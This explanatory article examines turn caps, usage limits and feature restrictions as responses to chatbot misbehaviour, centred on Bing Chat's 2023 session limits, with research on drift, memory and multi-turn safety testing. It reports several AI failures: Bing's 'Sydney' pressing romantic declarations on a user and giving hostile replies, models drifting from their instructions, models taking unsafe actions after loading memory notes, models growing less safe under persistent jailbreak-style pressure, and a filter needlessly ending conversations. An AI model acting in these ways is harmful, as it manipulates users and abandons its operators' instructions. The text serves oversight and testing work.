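# Conversation length caps and feature restrictions as remedies for misbehaving chatbots

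## What these limits change in a chatbot and what they leave alone

In February 2023 Microsoft limited conversations with Bing Chat, the chatbot in its search engine, to five exchanges each. It did so as users were reporting odd and even disturbing replies, according to Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses*. In November 2025 Character.AI, a service on which people talk with AI personas, ended free-form chat for users under 18, after announcing the change earlier (Fortune, 2025). Both restrictions changed how people could use the chatbots, but not the models that write the replies.

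A maker that finds a fault in a chatbot already in public use can also retrain the model, which takes time and may not work, or withdraw the product. Microsoft withdrew an earlier chatbot, Tay, within 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, within three days. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with AI models after release, cites both cases. It argues for having partial restrictions ready as well, since a full shutdown can break whatever customers have built on the model. Limits on conversation length and features are partial restrictions, and what they can achieve depends on how a conversation reaches the model.

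### How a conversation reaches the model

Apart from some randomness in word choice, a chatbot's reply depends only on its model's weights and the context. The weights are numbers, fixed by training, that determine how the model responds to any given text. The context is all the text the model reads before it writes a reply.

The model's weights stay the same from one message to the next, while the context grows. A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply to it. When the user sends a sixth message, the software combines it with the first five turns and runs the model on all of it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tells developers that each request to its models is "independent and stateless". For the model to explain a joke it told earlier, the joke has to be in the input again. OpenAI can store the history for the developer, but it still bills all the earlier text as input at every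 turn.

The chatbot's own replies are part of that input. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that, for Claude models, the output of each turn becomes input for the next. So a strange answer at turn 4 is in the context at turn 5, and normally at every later turn, where it can affect what the model writes.

The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, comes before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System prompts* notes that the Claude apps use one at the start of every conversation to supply current information and encourage certain behaviours. Microsoft called its version the "metaprompt". According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the model received each message to Bing Chat along with the metaprompt, recent conversation history and the top search results. Products can drop the oldest text or replace it with a summary once a conversation gets long,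 so the context is not always the same as the transcript the user sees.

A session, finally, is a run of turns that share one context and end when that context is cleared.

### What a growing context does to the instructions

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI estimates that one token is roughly three-quarters of an English word. Suppose a system prompt has 1,000 tokens and each turn adds 300. After 5 turns, the context holds 2,500 tokens and the system prompt makes up 40% of it. After 30 turns, the context holds 10,000 tokens and the system prompt makes up 10%. In general, the system prompt's share after *n* turns is *S* / (*S* + *nT*), where *S* is the number of tokens in the prompt and *T* is the number in each turn.

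The system prompt's share of the context depends on its length and the length of each turn. An example in Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent has a system prompt of 4,200 tokens, which at 300 tokens a turn would still make up 74% of the context after 5 turns and 32% after 30. Turns are also a crude measure of length, because a user who pastes a 9,000-token document into the first message immediately reduces a 1,000-token system prompt to about 10% of the context.

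This arithmetic illustrates dilution but does not prove that behaviour changes, because a prompt's share of the text is a poor guide to its influence. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) gave open models two different prompts followed by the same human-written passage, and measured how far the models' internal states still differed as the passage went on. The difference faded more slowly than the prompt's share. When a long text grows tenfold, the share falls to about a tenth of its earlier value, while the difference, at the rates Xiang measured in trained models, falls to between a fifth and a little over a quarter. Even that difference is not a direct measure of behaviour.

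The change that matters to a chatbot's maker is conversational drift, a shift in tone, persona or compliance with instructions as a conversation grows. Microsoft used the term for replies in very long Bing sessions that were repetitive, unhelpful or out of keeping with the intended tone. Researchers have measured this kind of drift, and the system prompt's shrinking share of the text seems to explain at most part of it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a chatbot with different system prompts talk to each other for eight rounds. At each round they checked whether one copy still followed its own prompt, such as an instruction to answer only in French. LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model of the time, gradually stopped doing so. It also began to follow the other copy's instructions, which it had never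 received and could only have picked up from the conversation. The system prompt's shrinking share would not produce that by itself, so the later text was also influencing the model.

Li and colleagues also tracked how much weight one component of a smaller model gave to the system prompt. The weight held steady while the model was writing and dropped sharply between turns. Dilution by added text alone would have produced a smooth decline. The result covers only one component of one model, but it is a modest reason to count turns as well as tokens.

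Newer models drift too. *SEQUOR* (2026), a test of whether models keep to users' constraints over 50 turns, found that performance fell by an average of 27% from the first turn to the last when users added or replaced constraints along the way. Models can also drift in short conversations. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), they departed from a brief within six turns, when the conversation filled at most 6.3% of the text they could take in, so a lack of room does not explain the drift. The paper suggests that part of the effect may be adaptation to whatever the user said last. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off in its tests. If a product behaves like that, a cap set well beyond the levelling-off point lets users reach the full extent of the drift before the session ends.

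With results this mixed, a maker cannot assume that a fault comes from length. It has to test its own product.

### Four kinds of limit

A length cap sets a maximum number of turns per session, after which the user must start again with a cleared context. It changes the context the model receives by keeping it short. The Bing limit was a length cap. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, Bing counted a question and its reply as one turn and prompted the user to start a new topic after five turns. In the example above, a cap of five turns keeps the system prompt's share at or above 40%.

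A usage limit sets a maximum number of turns or amount of time per day across all sessions. It changes exposure, meaning how much contact a person has with the chatbot, but not the context. Microsoft imposed a limit of 50 turns a day alongside its cap on session length. The daily limit alone would have allowed a single session of 50 turns, by the end of which a 1,000-token prompt would make up only about 6% of the context. The cap split those 50 turns into ten sessions, each starting with a fresh context. A cap alone would not limit total exposure, because a user could keep opening new sessions all day.

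Reminders, which are notices to the user, are the mildest of these measures. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* describes one that appears after an hour of talking to a chatbot. A reminder reduces exposure if the user acts on it and otherwise changes nothing. Researchers also use the word for text that software inserts into the context to restate the *model's* instructions. The user may never see this text. *Drift No More?* tested reminders of this second kind and found that they shifted the level at which drift settled.

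A feature restriction withdraws a function from some or all users. Character.AI withdrew open-ended chat with AI characters from minors only, and planned to offer them videos, stories and streams with characters instead. Restricting a feature by age also requires age assurance, which means estimating or verifying users' ages.

*Deployment Corrections* groups these measures slightly differently, with caps on the number of prompts under "access frequency limits" and session resets under "capability or feature restrictions". This fits the distinction between exposure and context reasonably well, but the second category also includes fine-tuning a model to remove a dangerous capability. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights, so anyone judging a company's response to an incident should consider it separately from the other measures.

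None of the four limits changes the model's weights, so given the same context, the model is exactly as likely to produce a bad reply as it was before. A length cap makes some contexts hard to reach through the product, but it doesn't prevent faults that appear on the first turn. Because the model receives a conversation only as text, a user may be able to rebuild a long one by pasting an old transcript into a new session, and a developer with uncapped access to the same model can do so directly.

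### Why clearing the context works, and how memory weakens it

A session's history reaches the model only as text in the context. Once the software clears that text, the next input consists of the system prompt, the new message and any search results, as in a first conversation. The bad session does not change the model's weights. The company may later produce a changed model by training on stored chats, but that is a separate step.

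The reset is complete only if nothing else carries text into the new conversation. Many chatbots now have a memory feature that carries information between sessions. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats and saved memories among the sources that can shape a new conversation, and warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. Even a temporary chat, which creates no memories, can draw on existing ones unless the user chooses otherwise at the start. The carried text may be short. In Anthropic's example for its coding agent, notes from earlier sessions take up 680 tokens and are loaded before the user types anything.

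Short notes from one session can strongly affect a model's behavior in the next. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had models go through a harmless session, write a note about it, and then start a fresh session with that note loaded. In one experiment, the user had described a painful event and asked for kindness. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 later compared the user's poem with a better one, it preferred the user's 55% of the time with such notes and 21% without. In another, the user had told the model to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores. With those notes, the same model took unsafe actions in 66% to 81% of episodes in simulated high-stakes tasks, up from under 1%. Liang and colleagues deliberately chose tasks where the earlier preference did not apply, so these figures show how strong the carry-over can be but are weak evidence of how often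 it happens in ordinary use.

In the experiments on unsafe actions, the model's own notes usually did more harm than the full transcript of the same session. A product with a length cap that clears the transcript after five turns but keeps the notes may therefore be removing the less harmful of the two.

Text carried over from earlier conversations can also protect people. OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk, because a request can look innocent when the warning signs were in a previous conversation. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others, after an update that combined the summaries with training in how to use them. A full reset would delete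 these notes. A developer who imposes a cap therefore has to decide what may carry over between sessions, and test the cap with memory on if people use the product that way.

### The order of work

*Deployment Corrections* divides incident response into preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery. Recovery includes a process for safely restoring service. For the limits described here, the work has seven steps. In an emergency, a provisional limit may have to come first, with the diagnosis done while it is in force.

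1. Diagnose the fault. Find out whether it depends on the length of the conversation, on who is using the chatbot, or on neither.
2. Choose the limit that alters whatever the fault depends on. A daily limit is the wrong tool for a fault that appears at turn 12 of a single session.
3. Set it: how many turns, how many hours, which functions, which users.
4. Enforce it, which includes dealing with memory, pasted transcripts and false ages.
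5. Test what remains by running the model *without* the limit, on the kind of context that used to cause trouble. Good behaviour under a cap is no evidence about the contexts that the cap rules out.
6. Repair the cause, through further training or through changes to the system prompt and the rest of what goes into the context.
7. Lift the limit, in stages if need be, once the repaired chatbot passes the tests that the old one failed.

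## Bing Chat's turn limit and how it was raised

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of testers on 7 February 2023. In its launch announcement, Microsoft (2023) called the search engine and its chat function a "copilot for the web". More than a million people joined the waitlist within 48 hours, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft is slowly lifting Bing Chat’s restrictive turn limits* (2023). At first, users could chat for as long as they wanted, in one session or over a whole day, according to gHacks' later article *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*.

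On the evening of 14 February, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to the chatbot for about two hours. He told The Ringer (2023) that the transcript ran to about 10,000 words. According to Fortune (2023), the replies were cordial at first, then mistrustful, and ended in declarations of love. Roose had asked about the chatbot's "shadow self", a term for the repressed, darker part of a person's mind, and it had given its secret name as Sydney. His column, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023), appeared on 16 February.

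### The two causes Microsoft gave

Microsoft published a review of Bing Chat's first week on 15 February. The review mentioned "a few 2 hour chat sessions", but it was not a reply to the column, which appeared a day later. Much of the review was positive, and it reported that 71% of testers had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up. In sessions of 15 or more questions, however, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone.

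Microsoft believed that in very long sessions, the model could lose track of which question it was answering. It also believed that the model sometimes answered in the tone of the user's messages, which could lead to a style Microsoft had not intended.

Only the confusion is mainly a problem of length. A user can be hostile in the first message, and a long session makes mirroring worse mainly by giving the model more of that tone to copy, including from its own earlier replies. Microsoft considered adding a tool that would let users refresh the context or start from scratch to address the confusion, and it wanted to give users finer control to address the tone. It expected that most people would never see the tone problem, because producing it took a lot of prompting.

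A few days later, Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge* attributed the trouble to "a handful of cases" and said internal testing would not typically find such long, intricate sessions. But a similar case had been public for months. Willison (2023), in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing*, pointed to a public support forum thread from 23 November 2022. In it, a user of an earlier version that Microsoft had tested in India reported a conversation very like the ones that made the news in February. Willison guessed that nobody on the relevant teams had seen the report, because it was so hard to understand. Old support threads are worth reading early when diagnosing a fault like this.

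### The cap of 17 February

Early on 17 February, the press was reporting that Microsoft might limit the length of conversations. *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) also cited a Microsoft spokesperson's figure that 90% of conversations had been shorter than 15 messages. The cap of 5 turns per session and 50 per day took effect the same day, three days after Roose's conversation. After the fifth turn, Bing did not answer again until the user cleared the context by clicking a broom icon next to the search box.

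Microsoft also defended the cap by reporting that the vast majority of users found what they were looking for within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

These figures mix turns with messages, and Microsoft did not define a message. If the user's questions and the chatbot's replies both count as messages, then 50 messages make 25 turns, and the 15 questions at which Microsoft said the problems occurred make about 30 messages. Between 1% and 10% of conversations would then have reached that length. If only the user's messages count, about 10% did.

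On either reading, the figures indicate how many conversations the cap would interrupt, but not how many bad replies it would prevent. Estimating the number prevented would require the share of sessions that went wrong at each length, which Microsoft did not give for any length in its three February posts.

Microsoft also did not explain why trouble at 15 questions called for a cap of 5. A cap of 14 would have been enough if the trouble really began at 15, but there are decent reasons for going lower. Fifteen was a rough description after one week of use rather than a measured threshold, and some hostile exchanges were short, including one about cinema times that the blogger Simon Willison had collected. A low cap also causes little inconvenience if most people finish within five turns. Microsoft may or may not have had any of these reasons in mind.

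According to Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*, users had been getting around the chatbot's safeguards with carefully planned series of prompts, and the five-turn cap also made this much harder.

### The filter on feelings, and the complaints

Microsoft restricted topics as well as turns. Popular Science reported that users noticed the daily limit, the session limit and a ban on discussing Bing itself on the same Friday. Willison also dated the filters on Bing's opinions and feelings to around 17 February. gHacks' *Microsoft trying to make Bing Chat AI emotionless* described the filters as a new step after the first increase in the cap, so Microsoft may have tightened them in stages.

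gHacks tried a few questions. When asked how it felt about being a search engine, Bing apologised and ended the conversation, and it met every further message with silence until the user started a new topic. When asked about its favourite film, it declined to answer but let the chat continue. Gizmodo's *Sydney, We Barely Knew You* described a similar exchange, in which a Bloomberg reporter asked to call the chatbot Sydney and Bing declared the conversation over.

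Unlike the length cap, which counted turns on any subject, the filter responded to the subject of the conversation and could end a session on the first turn. In effect, it was a feature restriction that prevented all users from talking with the chatbot about itself.

It also seems to have ended some conversations needlessly. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, later announced that Bing was refusing to continue "without obvious reason" less often. Search Engine Roundtable reported that these refusals had fallen by more than a factor of three in the worst category.

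Users complained about the limits for different reasons. Some told Microsoft that they needed longer chats to search effectively, while others missed the odd behaviour. One Reddit user wrote "We miss you" to Sydney, and TechRadar's *Microsoft’s tinkering with ChatGPT-powered Bing is doing more harm than good* argued that Microsoft had made Bing boring again by removing the weirdness. Raising the cap could satisfy the first group, but satisfying the second would mean bringing back the misbehaviour.

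### Marking who said what

On 24 February Parakhin announced a tagging system to address the confusion. According to a reply quoted in gHacks' *Bing Chat AI's new tagging system improves interactions significantly*, it "allows the model to disambiguate between different parts of the context". The tags separated the user's messages from the search results and the model's earlier replies.

The model continues the text in its context, so it has to infer who is speaking if nothing there reliably marks the speaker. Parakhin told Willison that users had exploited this by writing very rude or strange statements for several turns, until the model lost track of who had said what and began to predict the user's next message instead of replying. After a run of insults, that message is probably another insult, which the product then displays as Bing's reply.

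If this is right, the two causes in Microsoft's review overlap, because some of what looked like mirroring may have been the model writing the user's lines. It would also explain why conversation length mattered, since each extra turn is another chance for the model to mix up the speakers.

The explanation fits Roose's conversation less well. Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot professed love for Roose and tried to convince him to leave his wife. Roose was not declaring love for the chatbot, so a model predicting his next message would have been unlikely to write this. Something else must have contributed.

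In posts quoted in Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023), Parakhin said that tagging was a prerequisite for "Prompt v96", apparently a new version of the system prompt, and that this prompt was a prerequisite for raising the number of turns. The new prompt also changed the tone of voice and relaxed some constraints. Tagging changes how the software lays out the context, but Parakhin's description leaves open whether Microsoft also trained the model to use the tags, which would have changed its weights.

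### From 5 turns to 30

Microsoft raised one or both limits eight times in 104 days. The last column of the table lists other changes it made or announced at about the same time.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | Filter on talk about Bing itself |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | Tests of tone settings announced |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 | Tagging; new prompt due within days; ordinary searches no longer count |
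| 4 March | 8 | 100 | Tone settings; fewer "defensive or adversarial" replies |
| 7 March | 8 | 120 | Repair of an error that had cut sessions to 6 turns |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | Unspecified work on quality |
| 13 March | 15 | 150 | Test of shorter, faster replies in one tone setting |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 | None given; the new limit began as a weekend test |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 | Old conversations could continue up to the new limit |

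*Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions* (Comeau, 2023) dates the first increase in the limit to Tuesday 21 February, four days after the cap. Microsoft presented it as a first step towards the longer chats that users had asked for. Tagging was not yet in place, so Microsoft was probably responding to complaints, not raising the limit because it had fixed the problem.

The increase on 24 February applied only to the daily limit. Microsoft also stopped counting ordinary searches towards that limit. Until then, searches could use up part of a person's chat allowance, even though they had nothing to do with the chatbot's misbehaviour.

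Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023) reported that Parakhin confirmed the rise to 8 turns on 4 March. gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* treated the increase as a sign that tagging was working. That is plausible, but Parakhin had been planning to raise the limit when tagging went live, so the increase alone is weak evidence that tagging worked. Around this time, Microsoft added a turn counter with coloured lights below each reply because users could not easily tell when they would have to start again.

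The limit then dropped back to 6 by mistake. On 7 March Parakhin apologised for the error and gave the normal limits as 8 turns per session and 120 per day, according to OnMSFT (2023). The next day Yusuf Mehdi, Microsoft's consumer marketing chief, announced 10 turns per session. He said steady progress on the "quality of experience" had given the company confidence to expand the testing, according to Digital Trends, but he did not say how Microsoft measured quality. Neowin (2023) reported the move to 15 turns on 13 March.

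Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) dated the limit of 20 turns to 25 March. Michael Schechter, a Microsoft vice president, described it as a test over the weekend "to see how things go". Testing is a sensible way to relax a cap, because the company can restore the old limit without breaking a promise. Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) reported that Microsoft later made the increase permanent. Okemwa's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023) reported that Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's head of search and AI, announced the next increase, to 30 turns, on 1 June, more than two months after the limit of 20.

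Most of these pairs of limits allow ten full sessions a day. The exceptions fall between 24 February and 8 March, when the daily and session limits changed separately. The daily limit may also have been meant from the start to manage server load. gHacks noted that Bing Chat was still slow and sometimes failed with errors, and suggested that load might be one reason the daily limit had not risen with the session limit in early March.

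Microsoft's *Bing Preview Release Notes* for the June increase from 20 turns to 30 say that users could return to saved conversations that had reached the old limit and continue them. The earlier text apparently remained in the context, so if something had gone wrong in a conversation, raising the limit could revive the problem. A company can avoid this by applying a higher limit only to new sessions.

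### Several changes at once

Microsoft raised the cap to 15 turns on 13 March and above 15 on 25 March. From then on, people could again hold sessions as long as those in which Microsoft had first reported trouble, and the company later raised the limit further. This is some evidence that length alone did not cause the misbehaviour. Some change since mid-February had made long sessions acceptable, at least to Microsoft. Tagging is the best candidate, because it dealt with a specific mechanism and came before all the larger increases in session length.

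There are other candidates, though. Within the same few weeks, Microsoft changed the prompt, filtered the subjects that had produced the most disturbing replies, introduced tone settings and altered chat behaviours that had made replies seem defensive. Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* reported better contextual understanding in the same week as the rise to 15 turns. Replies in the "Balanced" tone setting were also becoming shorter, which reduced the amount of text that 15 turns put into the context. In its April 2023 account of its safety work on Bing, Microsoft said it was changing the product daily.

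The users changed as well. In February, some testers were deliberately looking for the chatbot's limits, but by June Microsoft had opened the preview to everyone. The share of conversations that went wrong could have fallen because fewer people were trying to make them go wrong, even with no change to the product.

To separate these explanations, Microsoft would have had to vary one thing at a time and count the bad replies. The system described in the April document could have helped. In it, a conversational program simulated a user chatting with Bing, and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, labelled the harmful content. But none of the announcements of higher limits gave a rate of bad replies before or after a change. The sequence shows that a company can cap sessions within days, repair the product while the cap is in place and then loosen it in steps, but not which repair worked or how much the cap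 helped.

Microsoft's two stated causes may also have been incomplete. In an April 2026 interview with Latent Space, a podcast on AI engineering, Parakhin recalled that Sydney's character was partly deliberate. The team had put a lot of effort into its personality because they had learned that a polite but slightly edgy chatbot draws people in. Parakhin added that the first version of Sydney, released in India, ran on a model from Microsoft and Nvidia rather than OpenAI, and that users there had already complained of "gaslighting".

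This is a recollection from three years later, and Parakhin did not blame the personality for the worst replies. But if it is accurate, a quirk of OpenAI's model is a less likely explanation than something the two versions shared, such as the intended personality or the way the software assembled the context. A chatbot designed to be edgy also starts closer to hostility. Tagging would not change that, and a cap would only leave less time for the chatbot to become hostile.

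### What became of the limit

By September 2023 the cap had become mainly a way to slow down bots and remind people to start a new conversation when they changed the subject. "Nobody hits 30, like, seriously," Parakhin wrote in a post reported by Search Engine Roundtable (2023). He added that Microsoft could have started the new conversation automatically, but that this would have required an extra call to the model and made Bing slower.

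Microsoft's formal explanation of the turn limit did not change. The April 2023 document presented the limit as a response to conversational drift and promised to evaluate other approaches. Microsoft's *The basics of Copilot in Bing* (February 2024), which uses the product's new name, repeats this almost word for word. A year after imposing the cap, and after all the increases, Microsoft still did not describe the drift as solved.

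Microsoft first removed the daily limit from the free version of Copilot, by 16 January 2024, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft lifts free Copilot daily limit* (2024), although it still watched for automated scraping. In April 2024 it removed the limits on both chats per day and turns per conversation, but only for business customers with a licence for Copilot for Microsoft 365, a paid product. Microsoft's *Features in Copilot* lists a limit of 30 turns per chat for people signed in with work or school accounts without the licence, and unlimited turns for those with it.

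It is not clear when the 30-turn cap ended for consumers. In February 2025, Microsoft's *Announcing Free, Unlimited Access to Think Deeper and Voice* offered all users "an extended conversation" by voice and unlimited use of a reasoning mode. That suggests the cap no longer applied to voice, but "unlimited" may refer to total use, not session length. In August 2026, Microsoft described free chat in the consumer app as "subject to available capacity and limits", without giving a number of turns. Such limits ration the service. A user who reaches one can pay for a higher limit or come back later, but can't get around it by clearing the context.

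## Testing whether the misbehaviour depends on conversation length

Microsoft capped the length of Bing Chat's sessions without saying how often the chatbot misbehaved at each length. A company that keeps conversation logs can measure this for its own chatbot, and should do so before it treats length as the cause.

### Measuring the onset rate

The onset of misbehaviour is the first turn in a session at which it appears. The onset rate at turn *t* is the probability that misbehaviour begins at that turn if it has not begun before. The estimate is

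*h*(*t*) = *d*(*t*) / *n*(*t*),

where *n*(*t*) is the number of sessions that reached turn *t* with no earlier bad reply, and *d*(*t*) is the number of those in which turn *t* produced the first one. If 4,000 sessions reach turn 6 cleanly and 12 go wrong there, the onset rate at turn 6 is 0.3%. A session that ended at turn 3 counts towards the first three turns and no others.

The share of sessions of each length that contain a bad reply is simpler than the onset rate but misleading, because it rises with length even when length does no harm. Every extra turn is another chance for something to go wrong. With a constant onset rate of 0.5% per turn, about 2.5% of sessions go wrong within 5 turns, 7% within 15 and 14% within 30. A five-turn cap would not lower the risk per turn, so someone who spreads 30 turns over six short sessions would still have a 14% chance of meeting a bad reply. A cap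 can prevent onsets among people who start again only if the onset rate rises with the turn number.

The misbehaviour rate at late turns is hard to measure because few sessions get that far. If 300 sessions reach turn 20 without misbehaviour and none occurs on that turn, the true rate there could still be about 1%. Pooling neighbouring turns, such as 16 to 20, helps by providing more data.

Most chatbot makers will use a second model to label replies, since there are too many for people to read. Suppose 50 of 10,000 replies are bad, and the labelling model catches all of them but also flags 2% of the good ones. That adds about 200 false alarms, so about four in five flags are wrong. If the false alarms are spread evenly over the turns, they can hide a real rise in bad replies as conversations get longer, so people need to check the flagged replies by hand.

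### What else changes as a conversation grows

Even a clear rise in the onset rate does not show that length is responsible, because people who have long conversations are not a random sample of users. Suppose 95% of users ask a search question, face a 0.1% risk per turn and leave after five turns. The other 5% are probing the chatbot, face a 2% risk per turn and stay for thirty turns. The onset rate rises tenfold, from about 0.2% per turn over the first five turns to 2% from the sixth, although no individual conversation became riskier as it went on.

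Selection can also hide a real effect of length. If the most provocative sessions go wrong early and drop out of the count, the calmer ones that remain make later turns look safe, so the misbehaviour rate can stay flat across turns.

Users' messages also differ between long and short conversations. A question about opening hours may take two turns, while a discussion of the chatbot's inner life can last for hours. A user who gets a refusal at turn 3 may ask again at turn 4, so later turns contain more repeated requests. People may also disclose more as they go on. Kevin Roose's two-hour conversation with Bing was long, persistent, emotional and largely about the chatbot itself, so it cannot show which of these factors mattered.

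### The same final message after different histories

A tester can separate the effects of length and emotional content by keeping the final message fixed and changing only what comes before it. The test needs at least a short history, a long neutral one and a long emotional one. A short emotional history is also useful and takes little effort to add.

Comparing replies after the long and short neutral histories shows whether length itself makes replies worse. Comparing the long emotional history with the long neutral one shows whether emotional content makes them worse, and the short emotional history shows whether it does so even in a short conversation. The two long histories should match in tokens as well as turns, so that the effect of extra text isn't mistaken for an effect of emotion.

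Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) used a design of this kind in *Persistent Personas?*. They generated conversations of more than 100 turns, took ten evenly spaced starting portions of each, from nothing to the whole conversation, and asked the same test questions after every portion. This takes little compute, because each measurement needs only one new reply. They used two types of conversation, one made up of interview questions about the model's assigned character and the other of ordinary requests, such as recipes and travel plans.

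The final messages should include some that preceded bad replies in the logs and some harmless ones. Each combination needs many replies, because the model's word choice is partly random. A test needs about 200 replies per kind of history to tell a 10% rate of bad replies from a 20% rate, and about 2,300 to tell 1% from 2%. These figures assume an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% false-alarm rate. Using many histories with a few replies each is better than using a few histories with many replies each, because the wording of a single history can skew the result.

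Another test replaces the chatbot's earlier replies with filler to see whether those replies cause the problem. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with finished conversations in which a user had revealed a task piece by piece. They changed every earlier reply to "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. In a controlled comparison of 264 conversations, scores rose by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores rose by 0.068 when they repeated the word until the filler was as long as the original reply, so almost all of the gain came from removing what the model had written rather than from shortening the conversation.

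That experiment measured success at tasks, not misbehaviour, and it matched the filler by word count rather than token count. Across a larger set of pass-or-fail tasks, the edit turned 51% of failures into successes, but also 15% of successes into failures. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) provides similar evidence. It gave three models the same 48 final tasks, both with the dialogue history and with a fresh start. The model succeeded only with the fresh start in 34 pairings of model and task, and only with the history in 5.

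A replay also has to reproduce everything else in the context, including the system prompt, any memories and the search results. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, tried to reproduce the strange Bing replies of February 2023 with the same prompts and could not. If a developer replays a bad session and gets a polite answer, the replay may have left out whatever caused the misbehaviour, or the misbehaviour may be rare.

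### Subject and emotion

The best evidence that length is not enough by itself comes from *The Assistant Axis*, in which Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had the models play hundreds of characters, such as a bard, a ghost and a consultant, and recorded their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They then subtracted the average activations for the characters from the average for the model's normal assistant persona. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and a reply's position along it indicates how close the model is to its usual persona.

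Three other AI models then played the users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The three target models stayed within the range of their assistant persona in coding and writing conversations, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. This happened whichever model played the user.

Since the turn limit was the same for every subject, the number of turns cannot explain the difference. Lu and colleagues also found that the content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in a reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The models' persona therefore depended more on what the user had just said than on its position a turn earlier.

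The conversation history can still matter despite that finding, because what a user says at turn 12 depends on the first 11 turns. A long conversation may gradually lead the user to write the kind of message that triggers the misbehaviour. A cap would then help by ending the conversation before the user writes that message, unless the user opens the next session with it.

A model can also leave its usual persona in its first reply. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues assigned the model a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Later turns can also bring a model back toward its usual persona. In one conversation, Qwen began in the role of a criminal and consistently gave unethical information, but after several practical questions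 its activations returned to the normal range. It then refused the next harmful request about half the time.

These experiments used simulated users, and none of the three models was a frontier model even when the paper appeared. These limitations do not easily account for the contrast between subjects.

Emotional content can still affect a chatbot's behaviour after the subject has changed. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) had users disclose something deeply personal and then return to shallow talk. By the end of the disclosure, 38 combinations of model and behavioural measure differed from the shallow baseline. Four turns later, 30 still did, and the typical effect had shrunk to 58% of its original size. Some of this persistence is desirable. After one user mentioned panic attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol's advice still reflected this several turns later, when the user had moved on to practical matters. Clearing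 the context removes this attentiveness along with any drift.

Conversation history can also strengthen a pattern present from the start. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) questioned chatbots as either a therapist or an ordinary biographical interviewer would, with and without the earlier turns of the conversation. The history amplified the models' accounts of inner conflict, but the same pattern appeared in the first answer of a session. A length cap would have weakened the pattern without removing it.

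### Persistent pressure

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested a harder case, in which the user keeps pursuing a harmful goal after being refused. They tested three open models and had a second copy of each play the user. One goal concerned medical advice and the other weapons. A separate model classified every reply as safe or unsafe. Their depth figures count both the user's messages and the model's replies, so "depth 11" is the sixth reply and "depth 101" is the fifty-first.

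| Model and goal | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Safety on the first turn was a poor predictor of later safety. On the medical goal, Llama started with a perfect score and ended below GPT-OSS, which had started at 90%. Most of the decline came within the first six replies. A cap of 15 turns would therefore not have prevented most of it, and even a cap of five would have allowed much of it.

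After roughly 15 to 20 turns, the models' replies kept getting worse even though the same classifier rated about half or more of the simulated user's messages as harmless. This suggests that the earlier requests and concessions in the context were influencing the models, but it is not conclusive, since a message can look harmless and still pursue a harmful goal. Salmani and Lewis do not attribute the decline to length alone, because the number of turns, the user's pressure and the model's own concessions all grew together. A long neutral history before the first harmful request would have helped to separate these effects.

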